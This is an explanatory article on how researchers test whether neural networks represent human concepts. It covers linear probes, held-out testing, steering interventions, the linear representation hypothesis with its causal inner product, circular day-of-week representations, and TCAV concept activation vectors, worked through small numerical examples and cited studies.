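# Testing whether a neural network represents a human concept

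## What it means to say that a network represents a concept

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a chess position or a sentence, into an output, such as a move or the next word, through many steps of simple arithmetic. The numbers that govern this arithmetic come from training rather than from a programmer, so nobody knows at first what the intermediate results mean. Researchers who try to find out often report that a network "represents" a concept people already have a name for, such as a threat to the queen, the truth of a sentence, or fear.

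The developers of the systems make such claims too. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that they show "when and where these concepts are represented" in AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) reported in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of emotion concepts and that these "causally influence" its outputs. Both claims are about representation, but the second is much stronger because it includes a causal effect on what the model outputs.

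### Layers, activations and concepts

A network does its arithmetic in stages called layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its activations. Since a list of numbers is also a vector, one can picture the activations as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. The main body of AlphaZero's network has twenty layers with 16,384 activations each, so each of these layers maps every chess position to a point in a 16,384-dimensional space.

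In this line of research, a concept is a function that assigns a label or a number to every input. One of the simplest examples from McGrath and colleagues returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Others return a score, such as a measure of how freely one side's pieces can move. Researchers define the function without reference to the network, then test whether anything in the activations corresponds to it.

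Researchers usually test whether a network represents a concept with a probe, a small model trained to predict the concept from the network's activations without changing the network. Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed probes for image-recognition networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers, which can be put in many places at once and do not change the temperature.

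### A worked example in two dimensions

A researcher might test whether a tiny chess network represents the concept "the queen can be captured". One layer of the network has only two activations, h₁ and h₂. The researcher labels six positions by the rules of chess, runs them through the network and records the activations, then sets aside four more positions, G to J, for later.

| Position | Queen can be captured | (h₁, h₂) | Probe's reading |
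|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | (3, 1) | 1.5 |
| B | yes | (4, 3) | 1.5 |
| C | yes | (5, 2) | 4.5 |
| D | no | (1, 2) | −3.5 |
| E | no | (2, 4) | −3.5 |
| F | no | (3, 3) | −0.5 |
| G (held out) | yes | (4, 1) | 3.5 |
| H (held out) | yes | (4, 5) | −0.5 |
| I (held out) | no | (3, 4) | −1.5 |
| J (held out) | no | (2, 1) | −0.5 |

Neither activation alone determines the label. For instance, A and F both have h₁ = 3, but their labels differ. Combining the two activations works better. The average of the three "yes" points is (4, 2), and the average of the three "no" points is (2, 3). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, −1). This arrow, called a concept direction, points from the typical safe position to the typical dangerous one.

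To turn the concept direction into a probe, the researcher uses its two entries as weights and computes 2h₁ − h₂. The "yes" average is 6 and the "no" average is 1, so a sensible cutoff is halfway between them, at 3.5. The probe's reading is then 2h₁ − h₂ − 3.5, and the probe predicts that the queen can be captured when this is positive. It is a linear probe because it predicts from a weighted sum. The points where the reading is zero form a straight line in the plane, perpendicular to the concept direction. Other fitting methods would give somewhat different weights for the same six points.

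The probe gets all six positions right, but this proves very little. A straight line can separate three points in a plane into any two groups, unless the points lie on a line. Similarly, in higher dimensions, a linear probe that reads 16,384 activations can generally fit any labels on 16,385 positions, even labels assigned by coin flips. Researchers therefore test a probe on held-out inputs, which were not used to fit it. McGrath and colleagues fitted their probes for numerical concepts on 100,000 positions and tested them on 30,000 others.

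The test uses the four held-out positions, G, H, I and J. The probe is right about all of them except H, so it scores 75%. Answering "no" every time would score 50%. A real study would need far more positions but would follow the same procedure. If a probe predicts the concept well on held-out inputs, the concept is decodable from that layer.

In an intervention, the researcher does more than observe the activations: they pause the computation partway, change the activations, and let the remaining layers continue from the new values. The most common kind, steering, adds a multiple of the concept direction to the activations. In position D, for example, the queen is safe and the probe's reading is −3.5. To raise the reading to +3.5, the researcher divides the desired change, 7, by the squared length of the direction, 5, to get a multiple of 1.4. Adding 1.4 × (2, −1) to the activations (1,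 2) gives (3.8, 0.6), for which the probe's reading is +3.5.

The probe's new reading follows from arithmetic alone, so it doesn't show whether steering changes the network's move. Suppose the later layers depend only on h₁, and the network moves its queen away whenever h₁ is above 2.5. Steering has raised h₁ from 1 to 3.8, so the network now moves away a queen that was in no danger. If the later layers instead depend only on the sum h₁ + 2h₂, the move doesn't change, because the sum is 5 both before and after steering. The activations in the table, the probe and its score are identical in the two cases, so probing this layer cannot distinguish the two networks.

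### Three claims in one word

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, complains that machine learning uses "representation" so loosely that the word no longer identifies a useful kind of thing. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), written by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts their fields' uses of the word into three levels. An internal state may carry information about something, it may hold it in a usable format, and the system may use that information. When researchers probe a network, these levels correspond roughly to three claims.

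The weakest meaning is that some probe can decode the concept from the network's activations. This alone is a nearly empty claim, because a concept is a function of the input. If the activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe can compute any concept from them, just as it could from the input. A layer also cannot add information that the input lacked. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as raw computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would help a person in the savannah recognize the lion in time. Probes measure how accessible the information is, which depends on the kind of probe.

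A stronger claim is that the concept varies along a direction, so a weighted sum can read it off. This claim can be false even when the concept can be decoded. Suppose the "yes" points are (1, 1) and (4, 4) and the "no" points are (1, 4) and (4, 1). Both pairs have the same average, (2.5, 2.5), so no straight line separates them. A probe that can multiply is able to separate them, because (h₁ − 2.5) × (h₂ − 2.5) is positive for the first pair and negative for the second. Baker and colleagues give a biological example, in which the signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but the brain has to process them further before a linear readout can recover it. Researchers care about linear readouts partly because a network's own layers work largely by weighted sums, so the next layer could in principle pick up in one step whatever a linear probe can extract.

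The third claim is that the network uses the concept. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Drawing on Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, they list three criteria for representation from mainstream philosophy: the activations carry information about the feature, they influence behaviour in a way that matters for the task, and the network is capable of misrepresenting the feature. They point out that ordinary probing gives evidence only for the first criterion.

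The misrepresentation criterion is easy to overlook. In the worked example, the probe failed on position H. The fitted direction may have been slightly off, or the network itself may have misjudged the position and would have left its queen to be taken. Either error would lower the probe's score in the same way.

The standard in machine learning practice is looser. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), for example, treats a linear probe that separates examples of a concept from unrelated examples as evidence that the model has learned the concept. Baker and colleagues decline to call any of their levels the correct one, arguing that different research projects need different notions. That seems right, as long as people say which notion they mean. The simplest way to do so is to reserve "represents" for the first two claims and "uses" for the third.

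The difference matters in practice, as a study of a robot controller shows. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5, a network that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Their concept was task progress, defined as the share of the task's time remaining. A linear probe on an early layer predicted it with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. Then they changed a noun in the instruction, so that "put the pear onto the plate" became "put the apple onto the plate", and kept the images the same. The probe's prediction hardly changed, even though a robot moving the pear makes no progress on moving the apple. They trained a second probe on a later layer and included swapped instructions in its training examples. This probe did respond to the swap, but its R² on ordinary inputs was only 0.33.

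Finally, Bhardwaj and colleagues tried steering the network by shifting its early-layer activations to register more progress than the robot had made. Probes at the later layers showed no change, and the robot's actions did not come to resemble those of a later stage of the task. They conclude that progress is decodable but not steerable. However, the direction they added came from an early-layer probe, not from the later one that had learned to respond to instructions. The failure is evidence against that particular direction, but the network might still keep track of progress in some other way.

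### The argument in five premises

Someone who claims that a network represents a concept, and also uses it, needs five premises.

1. A probe predicts the concept from the activations on new inputs.
2. The probe is too simple to have computed the concept itself.
3. The probe's score is higher than surface features of the input allow.
4. No accompanying attribute explains the score.
5. Changing the activations along the concept direction changes the network's behaviour as a change in the concept would.

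The first is what we observe in held-out testing. The second comes from a worry about language that Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. When a probe labels nouns and verbs correctly, the activations may encode grammar, or the probe may merely have learned grammar itself. The probe in the worked example consists of two weights and a cutoff, so it is hard to see how it could contain the rules for capturing a queen.

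A probe's score also needs a baseline for comparison. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. One possible baseline is the score achievable from surface features, which are properties that take hardly any computation to extract from the input, such as whether the queen has left its starting square. If that fact alone gave the right answer for three of the four held-out positions, the probe's 75% would not be evidence that the network had computed anything about captures.

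An attribute that accompanies a concept need not be superficial. In chess, players whose queen is about to be captured are often losing for other reasons, and a network may need as much computation to detect that a side is losing as to detect the threat to its queen. A probe trained to detect the threat would still score well if it detected the losing position instead. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows that two equally accurate probes can contain different mixtures of the target concept and such an attribute.

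The last words of the fifth premise matter most, because almost any network will behave differently if its activations are pushed far enough. When steered, the chess network should do what it does when its queen really is in danger, and a random blunder would not count. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, describes steering as a way to test whether a direction found by a probe has a causal influence on behaviour.

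Premises 1 to 4 support the word "represents". Premises 2 to 4 rule out explanations of the success reported in premise 1 that don't require the concept to be present in the activations. If the probe is linear, premises 1 to 4 also support the claim that the concept lies along a direction. The word "uses" requires premise 5, because Barez and colleagues list "the model uses" a property among the conclusions that nobody should draw from probing alone.

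## Linear representation: three meanings and their limits

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in their activations. "Linear" can mean at least three things here. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) tries to unify them in one theory.

- Separation: a linear probe can tell inputs that have the concept from inputs that lack it.
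- Shared direction: in every counterfactual pair (two inputs that differ in the concept and in nothing else), subtracting one input's activations from the other's gives a positive multiple of the same vector.
- Steering: adding that vector to the activations changes the concept in the network's output and leaves other concepts alone.

A concept can pass the separation test without having a shared direction. Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂, and three counterfactual pairs go from "no" to "yes": (1, 3) to (3, 3), (1, 1) to (3, 5), and (1, 5) to (3, 1). Every "no" point has h₁ = 1 and every "yes" point has h₁ = 3, so a probe with its cutoff at h₁ = 2 makes no mistakes. But the differences are (2, 0), (2, 4) and (2, −4), no two of which are parallel.

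Conversely, the difference can be the same for every pair even when no cutoff separates the yes points from the no points. Suppose one pair runs from no at (0, 0) to yes at (1, 0), and another from no at (5, 0) to yes at (6, 0). Both differences are (1, 0), but the points lie on a line in the order no, yes, no, yes, so no cutoff separates them. Changing the concept moves the activations the same way each time, but another difference between the inputs moves them further. Neither test establishes what steering does, as the two chess networks in the worked example showed.

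### Reading a concept and steering it

Park and colleagues work with the last step of a language model, where the mathematics is simple. The model turns the text so far into a vector λ and has a fixed vector γ(w) for each word w it could output next. The probability of w is proportional to exp(λ · γ(w)). The dot product λ · γ(w) multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The counterfactual pairs are pairs of output words, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" for the concept male→female. The concept has a shared direction if the differences for every pair, such as γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(woman) − γ(man), are positive multiples of one vector.

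That direction then works as a probe, because

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · γ(queen) − λ · γ(king) = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)).

A weighted sum of the activations gives the log-odds that the model will choose the female word. This probe predicts the model's next word rather than a label that a researcher attached to the input. It is also unaffected by concepts that accompany gender in the data. If French texts were mostly about men, an ordinary probe for gender might detect French, but this one, whose direction comes from word pairs, would not.

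Steering is harder because the added vector must not change other concepts. Park and colleagues require this only for concepts that are causally separable from the target, meaning that each can vary independently of the other. Male→female and English→French are causally separable because every combination has a word: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English→French and English→Russian are not causally separable, because a word cannot change from English to both French and Russian at once.

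Suppose the male→female direction is (1, 0) and the English→French direction is (1, 1). Adding a vector to λ changes each concept's log-odds by the dot product of that vector with the concept's direction.

| Vector added to λ | Change in log-odds of female | Change in log-odds of French |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| (1, −1) | +1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | +1 |

Adding the gender direction makes the output more French as well as more female. The vector that changes only gender is (1, −1), so the right vector for reading a concept can differ from the right one for steering it.

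The two concept directions interfere because they are not orthogonal (at right angles): their dot product is 1, not 0. But orthogonality depends on the inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors that fixes lengths and angles. The dot product is only the most familiar such rule. Another is

⟨u, v⟩ = u₁v₁ − u₁v₂ − u₂v₁ + 2u₂v₂.

For (1, 0) and (1, 1), this rule gives 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0, so it makes the two directions orthogonal. Park and colleagues call an inner product causal if it makes all causally separable concepts orthogonal.

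A causal inner product also converts reading directions into steering directions. With u = (1, 0), the rule above reduces to v₁ − v₂, the ordinary dot product of v with (1, −1), which is the vector that changes only gender. With u = (1, 1), it reduces to v₂, the dot product of v with (0, 1), which is the vector that changes only language. Park and colleagues prove that this conversion works in general if there are enough causally separable concepts. In this sense, the causal inner product unifies the three meanings.

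Training gives the ordinary inner product no special status, so it is legitimate to use a different one. If we replace every word vector (a, b) in the example with (a − b, b), and every context vector (a, b) with (a, a + b), all dot products between contexts and words stay the same, so the model assigns every word the same probability as before. But the gender and language directions are now (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are orthogonal under the ordinary inner product. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues more generally that a probe's weights and a difference between activations are different kinds of object. A computer stores both as lists of numbers, but they respond differently to a change of coordinates. Reporting the angle between them therefore requires choosing an inner product, even if the researcher does so unknowingly.

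### Does it work in real models?

Nobody can list all the concepts in a real model, so Park and colleagues estimate the inner product from the vocabulary. They assume that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, knowing the value of one concept gives little information about a causally separable one. Many inner products fit this assumption. They use a convenient one, given by the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors, and admit they have no principle for preferring it.

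They tested it on LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, with 27 concepts that included verb forms, plurals and translations. For each concept, they compared each word pair's difference with the average difference of the remaining pairs. These differences were far more similar than those of random word pairs for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. The directions for most concepts were nearly orthogonal to one another. The French→Spanish direction, computed from single words, also separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones.

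The near-orthogonality is weaker evidence than it looks. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it occurs practically everywhere, even where it should not. Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) add in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that rescaling by the covariance matrix can produce the same effect without any causal separability.

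The exceptions are therefore more informative. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the same inner product to 28 pairs of European languages in three newer models. The remaining overlaps between language directions followed known similarities between the languages, a pattern chance would not produce. Steering with these directions shifted the models' output probabilities but gave only limited control over the text they generated.

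Relying on word pairs also limits the theory. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that truthfulness has no such pairs, because no single word makes "The earth is flat" untrue. They also note that "king" and "queen" differ in their first letter and their rank in a deck of cards, so even a good pair may stand for several concepts. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, have since extended the framework to concepts with no natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal.

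### Why training might produce directions

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) offer two reasons why concepts might come to be represented as directions in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. They model all text as generated by a set of yes-or-no concepts. The context fixes some of these concepts, and the next word settles the rest. For instance, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so the next word could be "king" or "queen".

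The log-odds formula above gives one reason. Suppose that, in every context that leaves gender open, the model's odds of female against male don't depend on the other concepts. Then λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) equals λ · (γ(woman) − γ(man)) for every such context. The two vector differences must therefore be equal, except for a component orthogonal to every such λ.

Real language rarely meets this condition. The other reason doesn't require it and is based on gradient descent, the procedure that trains a network by many small corrections. When the context has already fixed the gender, a word of the wrong gender should have probability zero, which the model can only approach by making the log-odds ever larger. Jiang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of the training problem, gradient descent then turns all the differences for one concept towards a single direction.

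They checked this by training small models on artificial data with three to seven concepts. Difference vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are orthogonal. They also found alignment in LLaMA-2, but it was weaker.

Both arguments, like the theory of the causal inner product, apply only to a model's last layer. Lee and colleagues observe that experiments usually show the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and they list the reason for this as an open problem.

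### A hypothesis that is hard to refute

Lee and colleagues also document how loosely people use the hypothesis. They found 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers cite the hypothesis to justify linear tools such as probes and steering without testing it.

A strong version of the linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent all the features they use as directions, and a few counterexamples are enough to refute it. Most papers rely on a weak version, which holds that networks represent some features this way. Counterexamples can't refute the weak version, because a defender can always reply that the failed concept was not one of those features. Evidence for the weak version also generalises poorly to other concepts. One well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?",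 but less than 30% on a larger collection.

Lee and colleagues propose that every claim should name the model, the layer, the concept and the data, and state whether it is about the formation of a representation or its use. This proposal is sensible, but its definition of formation only requires a linear probe to reach a set accuracy, so a concept could satisfy it without having a shared direction.

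### A test of shared directions in vision models

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested for shared directions in 46 vision encoders (networks that turn an image into a vector). They used ten changes of concept, such as two→three, clean→dirty and dog→horse. For each change, they sorted the images into groups that look quite different from one another. The groups for two→three were handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and patterns of dots.

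Photographs do not come in exact counterfactual pairs. A handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3, for example, also differ in style and stroke width. Within each group, Sonthalia and colleagues therefore paired the images to minimize the total distance between partners' vectors, assuming that images with similar vectors are alike in other respects. Then they set one pair aside, averaged the differences of the others, and measured the cosine similarity between this average and the remaining pair's difference. They used random pairs of images as the baseline.

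The similarity beat the baseline in 99.1% of tests when the direction and the pairs came from the same group, but in only 52.2% when they came from different groups. Across groups, the figure was 99.3% for dog→horse, 46.9% for two→three and 18.3% for dry→wet. Someone who had studied only handwritten digits might have concluded that they had found the direction from two to three, when in many of these networks that direction is specific to digits.

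Some networks did better. For two→three, a network trained on labelled images beat the random-pair baseline in 4 of the 12 comparisons across groups, and CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, beat it in all 12. But this baseline is easy to beat. CLIP's similarities across groups ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, while a perfectly shared direction would give 1. The imperfect pairing explains part of the shortfall, since CLIP's similarities were only 0.51 to 0.74 even within groups.

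### Exclusive-or and circles

A linear probe fails completely on some concepts. The four points in the previous section that no straight line could separate form an exclusive-or pattern, which arises when a concept depends on whether exactly one of two facts is true, such as "exactly one player has castled" in chess. Let a be 1 if White has castled and 0 otherwise, and let b be the same for Black. If a layer's activations are just a and b, a linear probe can read either fact but not the exclusive-or. The concept also has no shared direction, because White's castling changes the answer from "no" to "yes" if Black has not castled, and from "yes" to "no" if Black has.

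One more layer can let a linear probe detect that exactly one player has castled. Many networks contain units that replace negative numbers with zero. If a and b are each 1 when the corresponding player has castled and 0 otherwise, a unit that computes max(0, a + b − 1) outputs 1 only when both have. Then a + b − 2 × max(0, a + b − 1) equals 1 when exactly one has, so a linear probe will succeed on the next layer if it contains a, b and this unit. That success shows where the concept became linearly readable, but a layer with thousands of such units makes many combinations readable by accident. Redefining the concept can also remove the exactly-one pattern, as happened with networks trained on the board game Othello.

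Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models place the seven days of the week around a circle in calendar order. If Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday is near (0.62, 0.78), and each later day is another 51.4° around the circle. A straight line can separate any one day from the other six, so "it is Monday" passes the separation test. But "one day later" cannot have a single direction shared by all seven days, because the seven steps lead back to Monday and therefore add up to zero, while positive multiples of a single nonzero vector cannot add up to zero.

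Engels and colleagues call their circle linear because it lies in a flat plane, and also non-linear because the plane has two dimensions. Two weighted sums are enough to read the angle, one for its cosine and one for its sine. They tested whether models use the circle on questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. In early layers, moving the activations to another day's place on the circle, with everything else set to its average, affected the answers almost as much as replacing the whole layer. GPT-2, an older model, also has the circle but answered only 8 of the 49 correctly.

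A model may have such a circle without being able to count days, because the circle can come from word statistics. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show that how often two months appear near each other in text depends on the interval between them. They prove that a simple model trained only on these counts gives the months coordinates that are sines and cosines of the time of year, and that the leading pair traces a circle. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) generalize the proof to other symmetries and derive the sphere on which language models arrange celestial objects.

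The positions between the days on the circle also probably mean nothing. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle were continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured this effect in Llama 3.1 8B. Changing the hour moved a day by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, and a phrase like "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the activations along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a circle.

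### What a failed linear probe shows

When a linear probe fails, the concept may be missing from the activations, or it may be present in a form that no single weighted sum of them can capture. The researcher may also have defined the concept in a way that does not suit the network, or used too few examples. The failure is evidence against a direction for that concept at that layer and on those inputs, but not evidence that the concept cannot be decoded.

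The main argument for allowing non-linear probes is that linear ones may miss information the network can use. Lee and colleagues cite a 2021 study by White and others, in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. Networks are also non-linear, so later layers can compute the exclusive-or of a and b even if a linear probe can't recover it.

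The argument against non-linear probes rests on premise 2, that the probe is too simple to have computed the concept itself. A probe that can compute an exclusive-or will find the exclusive-or of a and b in any layer that contains both, even if the network never combines them. A non-linear probe also doesn't generally give a single direction for steering.

For these reasons, linear probes are the better default, and non-linear probes are most useful for checking whether a concept is present after a linear probe has failed to find it. Lee and colleagues describe proposals to report a probe's complexity, or the amount of data it needed, alongside its accuracy. Researchers can also choose the shape to fit in advance, as Engels and colleagues did when they fitted a circle to the days of the week. Such a probe has few extra weights for learning the concept itself, but it can still find structure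 that a single direction would miss.

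## Concept activation vectors: measuring sensitivity to a concept

A successful linear probe gives a researcher a direction, but its accuracy doesn't show whether the network's output depends on that direction. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) to measure this dependence. In the paper's standard example, TCAV tests whether an image classifier's output for "zebra" would rise if an image's activations moved in the direction of "striped".

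### The procedure

1. Collect examples of the concept, such as photos of striped objects, and a comparison set of random images. Neither set has to come from the network's training data.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The concept activation vector v has length 1, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side.
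4. For each zebra photo, compute how fast the zebra output changes as the activations move along v. This rate is the photo's sensitivity to the concept.
5. Compute the TCAV score, which is the share of zebra photos whose sensitivity is positive.

The fourth step needs some calculus. Let a be the activations for one photo and z(a) the network's raw output for "zebra", before the network converts its outputs to probabilities. The gradient ∇z(a) lists how fast z rises with each activation. The sensitivity is

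S = ∇z(a) · v,

which is the limit of [z(a + εv) − z(a)] / ε as ε shrinks to zero. In other words, S is the effect of steering by a tiny amount, per unit of steering.

A score near 1 means moving towards "striped" raises the zebra output for nearly every zebra photo. A score near 0 usually means the same move lowers the output, and a score near 0.5 means the effect has no consistent sign.

### An example with four photos

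Suppose the layer has two activations, and the classifier's boundary is perpendicular to (3, 4). This vector has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the later layers compute z = 10 + (h₁ − 3)(h₂ − 3). The gradient is then (h₂ − 3, h₁ − 3).

| Zebra photo | (h₁, h₂) | Gradient | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 2) | (−1, 1) | 0.2 |
| 2 | (2, 5) | (2, −1) | 0.4 |
| 3 | (1, 6) | (3, −2) | 0.2 |
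| 4 | (2, 1) | (−2, −1) | −2.0 |

For photo 1, the sensitivity is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.2. Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75, which suggests that stripes favour "zebra". But the average sensitivity is −0.3, because the one negative value is much larger in magnitude than the others. The two results differ because the TCAV score uses only the sign of each sensitivity. Kim and colleagues point this out and note that one could use a measure that includes magnitudes.

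Photo 4 also shows that the sensitivity is a local measurement, so its sign can be wrong for a large step. The photo's zebra output is 12, and a small step along v lowers it, as the negative sensitivity indicates. But a step of 5v moves the activations from (2, 1) to (5, 5), where the output is 14.

In many classifiers, the class outputs are weighted sums of the last layer's activations. The gradient of a class output at that layer is then the same for every photo, so the score for almost any vector is exactly 0 or 1, however weak the effect.

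*TCAV Image*, a tutorial for the Captum software library, tests the image classifier GoogLeNet with 120 striped images and 50 zebra photos. At one layer, the score, which depends only on signs, was 1.0 with each of two random comparison sets, but the measure of magnitude was 2.20 with the first set and 1.08 with the second.

### The significance test

Any two sets of images produce a vector, even if both are random. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with new random comparison sets, typically 500 times. They use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, and halve the usual significance threshold because they test two hypotheses.

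Suppose a second comparison set gives v = (0.8, 0.6) in the example above. The sensitivity of photo 1 changes from 0.2 to −0.2, and the score falls from 0.75 to 0.5. If four runs give 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, their average is 0.6875 and their standard deviation is 0.125. The test statistic is the distance from 0.5 divided by the standard error:

t = (0.6875 − 0.5) / (0.125 / √4) = 3.0.

With only four runs, t would have to exceed about 4.2 to pass at a halved 5% threshold, so this result isn't significant.

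With 500 runs, the test is very easy to pass. An average score of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1 would give t ≈ 4.5, even though the effect has almost no consistent sign. Passing shows that the average reliably differs from 0.5, not that the concept matters much. At the other extreme, the example in Kim and colleagues' released code uses only two random sets.

The test also redraws only the comparison images, so if the striped photos share something else, such as being mostly of fabric, every run has the same flaw. Captum adds a useful control by running the procedure on pairs of random sets. The scores for the two sets in these pairs overlapped, as they should, while the scores for stripes and random images did not.

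### The original experiments

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and to a later image classifier, Inception V3. They found that stripes were important for the class "zebra", red for "fire engine", and Siberian husky for "dogsled". They also found unintended associations, with the concept "female" highly relevant to "apron" and one racial group highly relevant to "ping-pong ball". Thirty images per concept were enough to show that arms were important for "dumbbell", which fits earlier visualizations in which the network's dumbbells had an arm attached.

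The significance test was useful at one layer of GoogLeNet, where "dotted" had a high score for zebras but its vectors failed the test. Many of these results, however, use relative vectors, which separate a concept from related concepts instead of from random images. For example, a vector for stripes might separate striped textures from dotted and meshed ones, so its score measures the effect of stripes relative to those textures.

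Most of these findings are plausible, but that is weak evidence because people chose concepts they expected to matter. The strongest evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Kim and colleagues could estimate the right answer independently. They wrote a caption in each of a set of photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks, each on a version of the data with a different share of the captions replaced by random words. A network could learn to recognize a cab from the picture, from the word "cab", or from both.

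Testing the networks on images without captions showed whether they had learned to use the picture or the caption. Accuracy on cabs stayed high for all four networks, so the networks must have relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions was higher in the networks trained on noisier captions. The TCAV scores matched both patterns. The score for the picture was high for cabs in all four networks, and for cucumbers it rose with the caption noise.

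The researchers also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output, and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the network. People correctly identified which mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. This comparison favours TCAV, but the task was easy for it because a picture and a printed word are very different concepts, and the researchers knew in advance that these were the two candidates.

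The last experiment tested a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4 using photos of the retina. For grade 4, the scores were high for the signs that doctors use to diagnose it and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, the score was also fairly high for a type of aneurysm that points to a higher grade, which fits the fact that the network often graded mild cases as moderate. A doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the network to give these aneurysms less weight at grade 1. Kim and colleagues did not alter the images to check whether the aneurysms caused the errors, so this remains a plausible hypothesis.

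### Sensitivity and decodability

Fitting the vector also produces a probe. Its accuracy on held-out images measures how well the concept can be decoded from a layer's activations, which the TCAV score does not measure. Kim and colleagues found that probes for colours were accurate at every layer, while probes for objects improved in later layers.

No probe on the layer could tell apart the two chess networks in the first section, but their sensitivities to the concept can differ. Their shared concept direction was (2, −1). Suppose the output for moving the queen is h₁ in one network and h₁ + 2h₂ in the other. The gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 2), so the sensitivities are 2 and 0. They differ because sensitivity also depends on the later layers.

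The TCAV score works badly for the second network, though. A sensitivity of zero isn't positive, so the score is 0, the same as if the concept always lowered the output. If the fitted direction is slightly off, the sensitivities become either all slightly positive or all slightly negative across positions, so the score is 1 or 0 by chance.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) say in *α-TCAV* that probe accuracy shows whether a network encodes a concept, and that sensitivity shows whether the network uses it. The claim about sensitivity is too strong. Premise 5 is about the network's behaviour, but TCAV measures how a tiny change affects one output, and the network may still choose the same class after that change. TCAV also assumes that v is the right direction to move in.

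### Other ways to compute the vector

That assumption is doubtful when v comes from a classifier, because a good direction for reading a concept can be a bad one for steering it, as the previous section showed.

Suppose stripes shift the activations by (1, 1), while photo brightness, which is unrelated to stripes, scatters the activations widely along h₁. The best classifier gives h₁ little weight, so its vector is close to (0, 1). If the zebra output is h₁ − h₂, its gradient is (1, −1). Adding stripes changes the output by 1 − 1 = 0, but the sensitivity along the classifier's vector is about −1 for every photo. The TCAV score is therefore 0, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that stripes lower the zebra output.

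*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this problem with simulated data. They propose using the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, which they call a pattern-CAV. In the example, this gives a vector along (1, 1) and the correct sensitivity of zero. The first section found the direction (2, −1) the same way. The method assumes that the activations depend linearly on the label and that everything else averages out. Brightness averages out if striped and random photos are equally bright on average, but an attribute that usually accompanies stripes does not.

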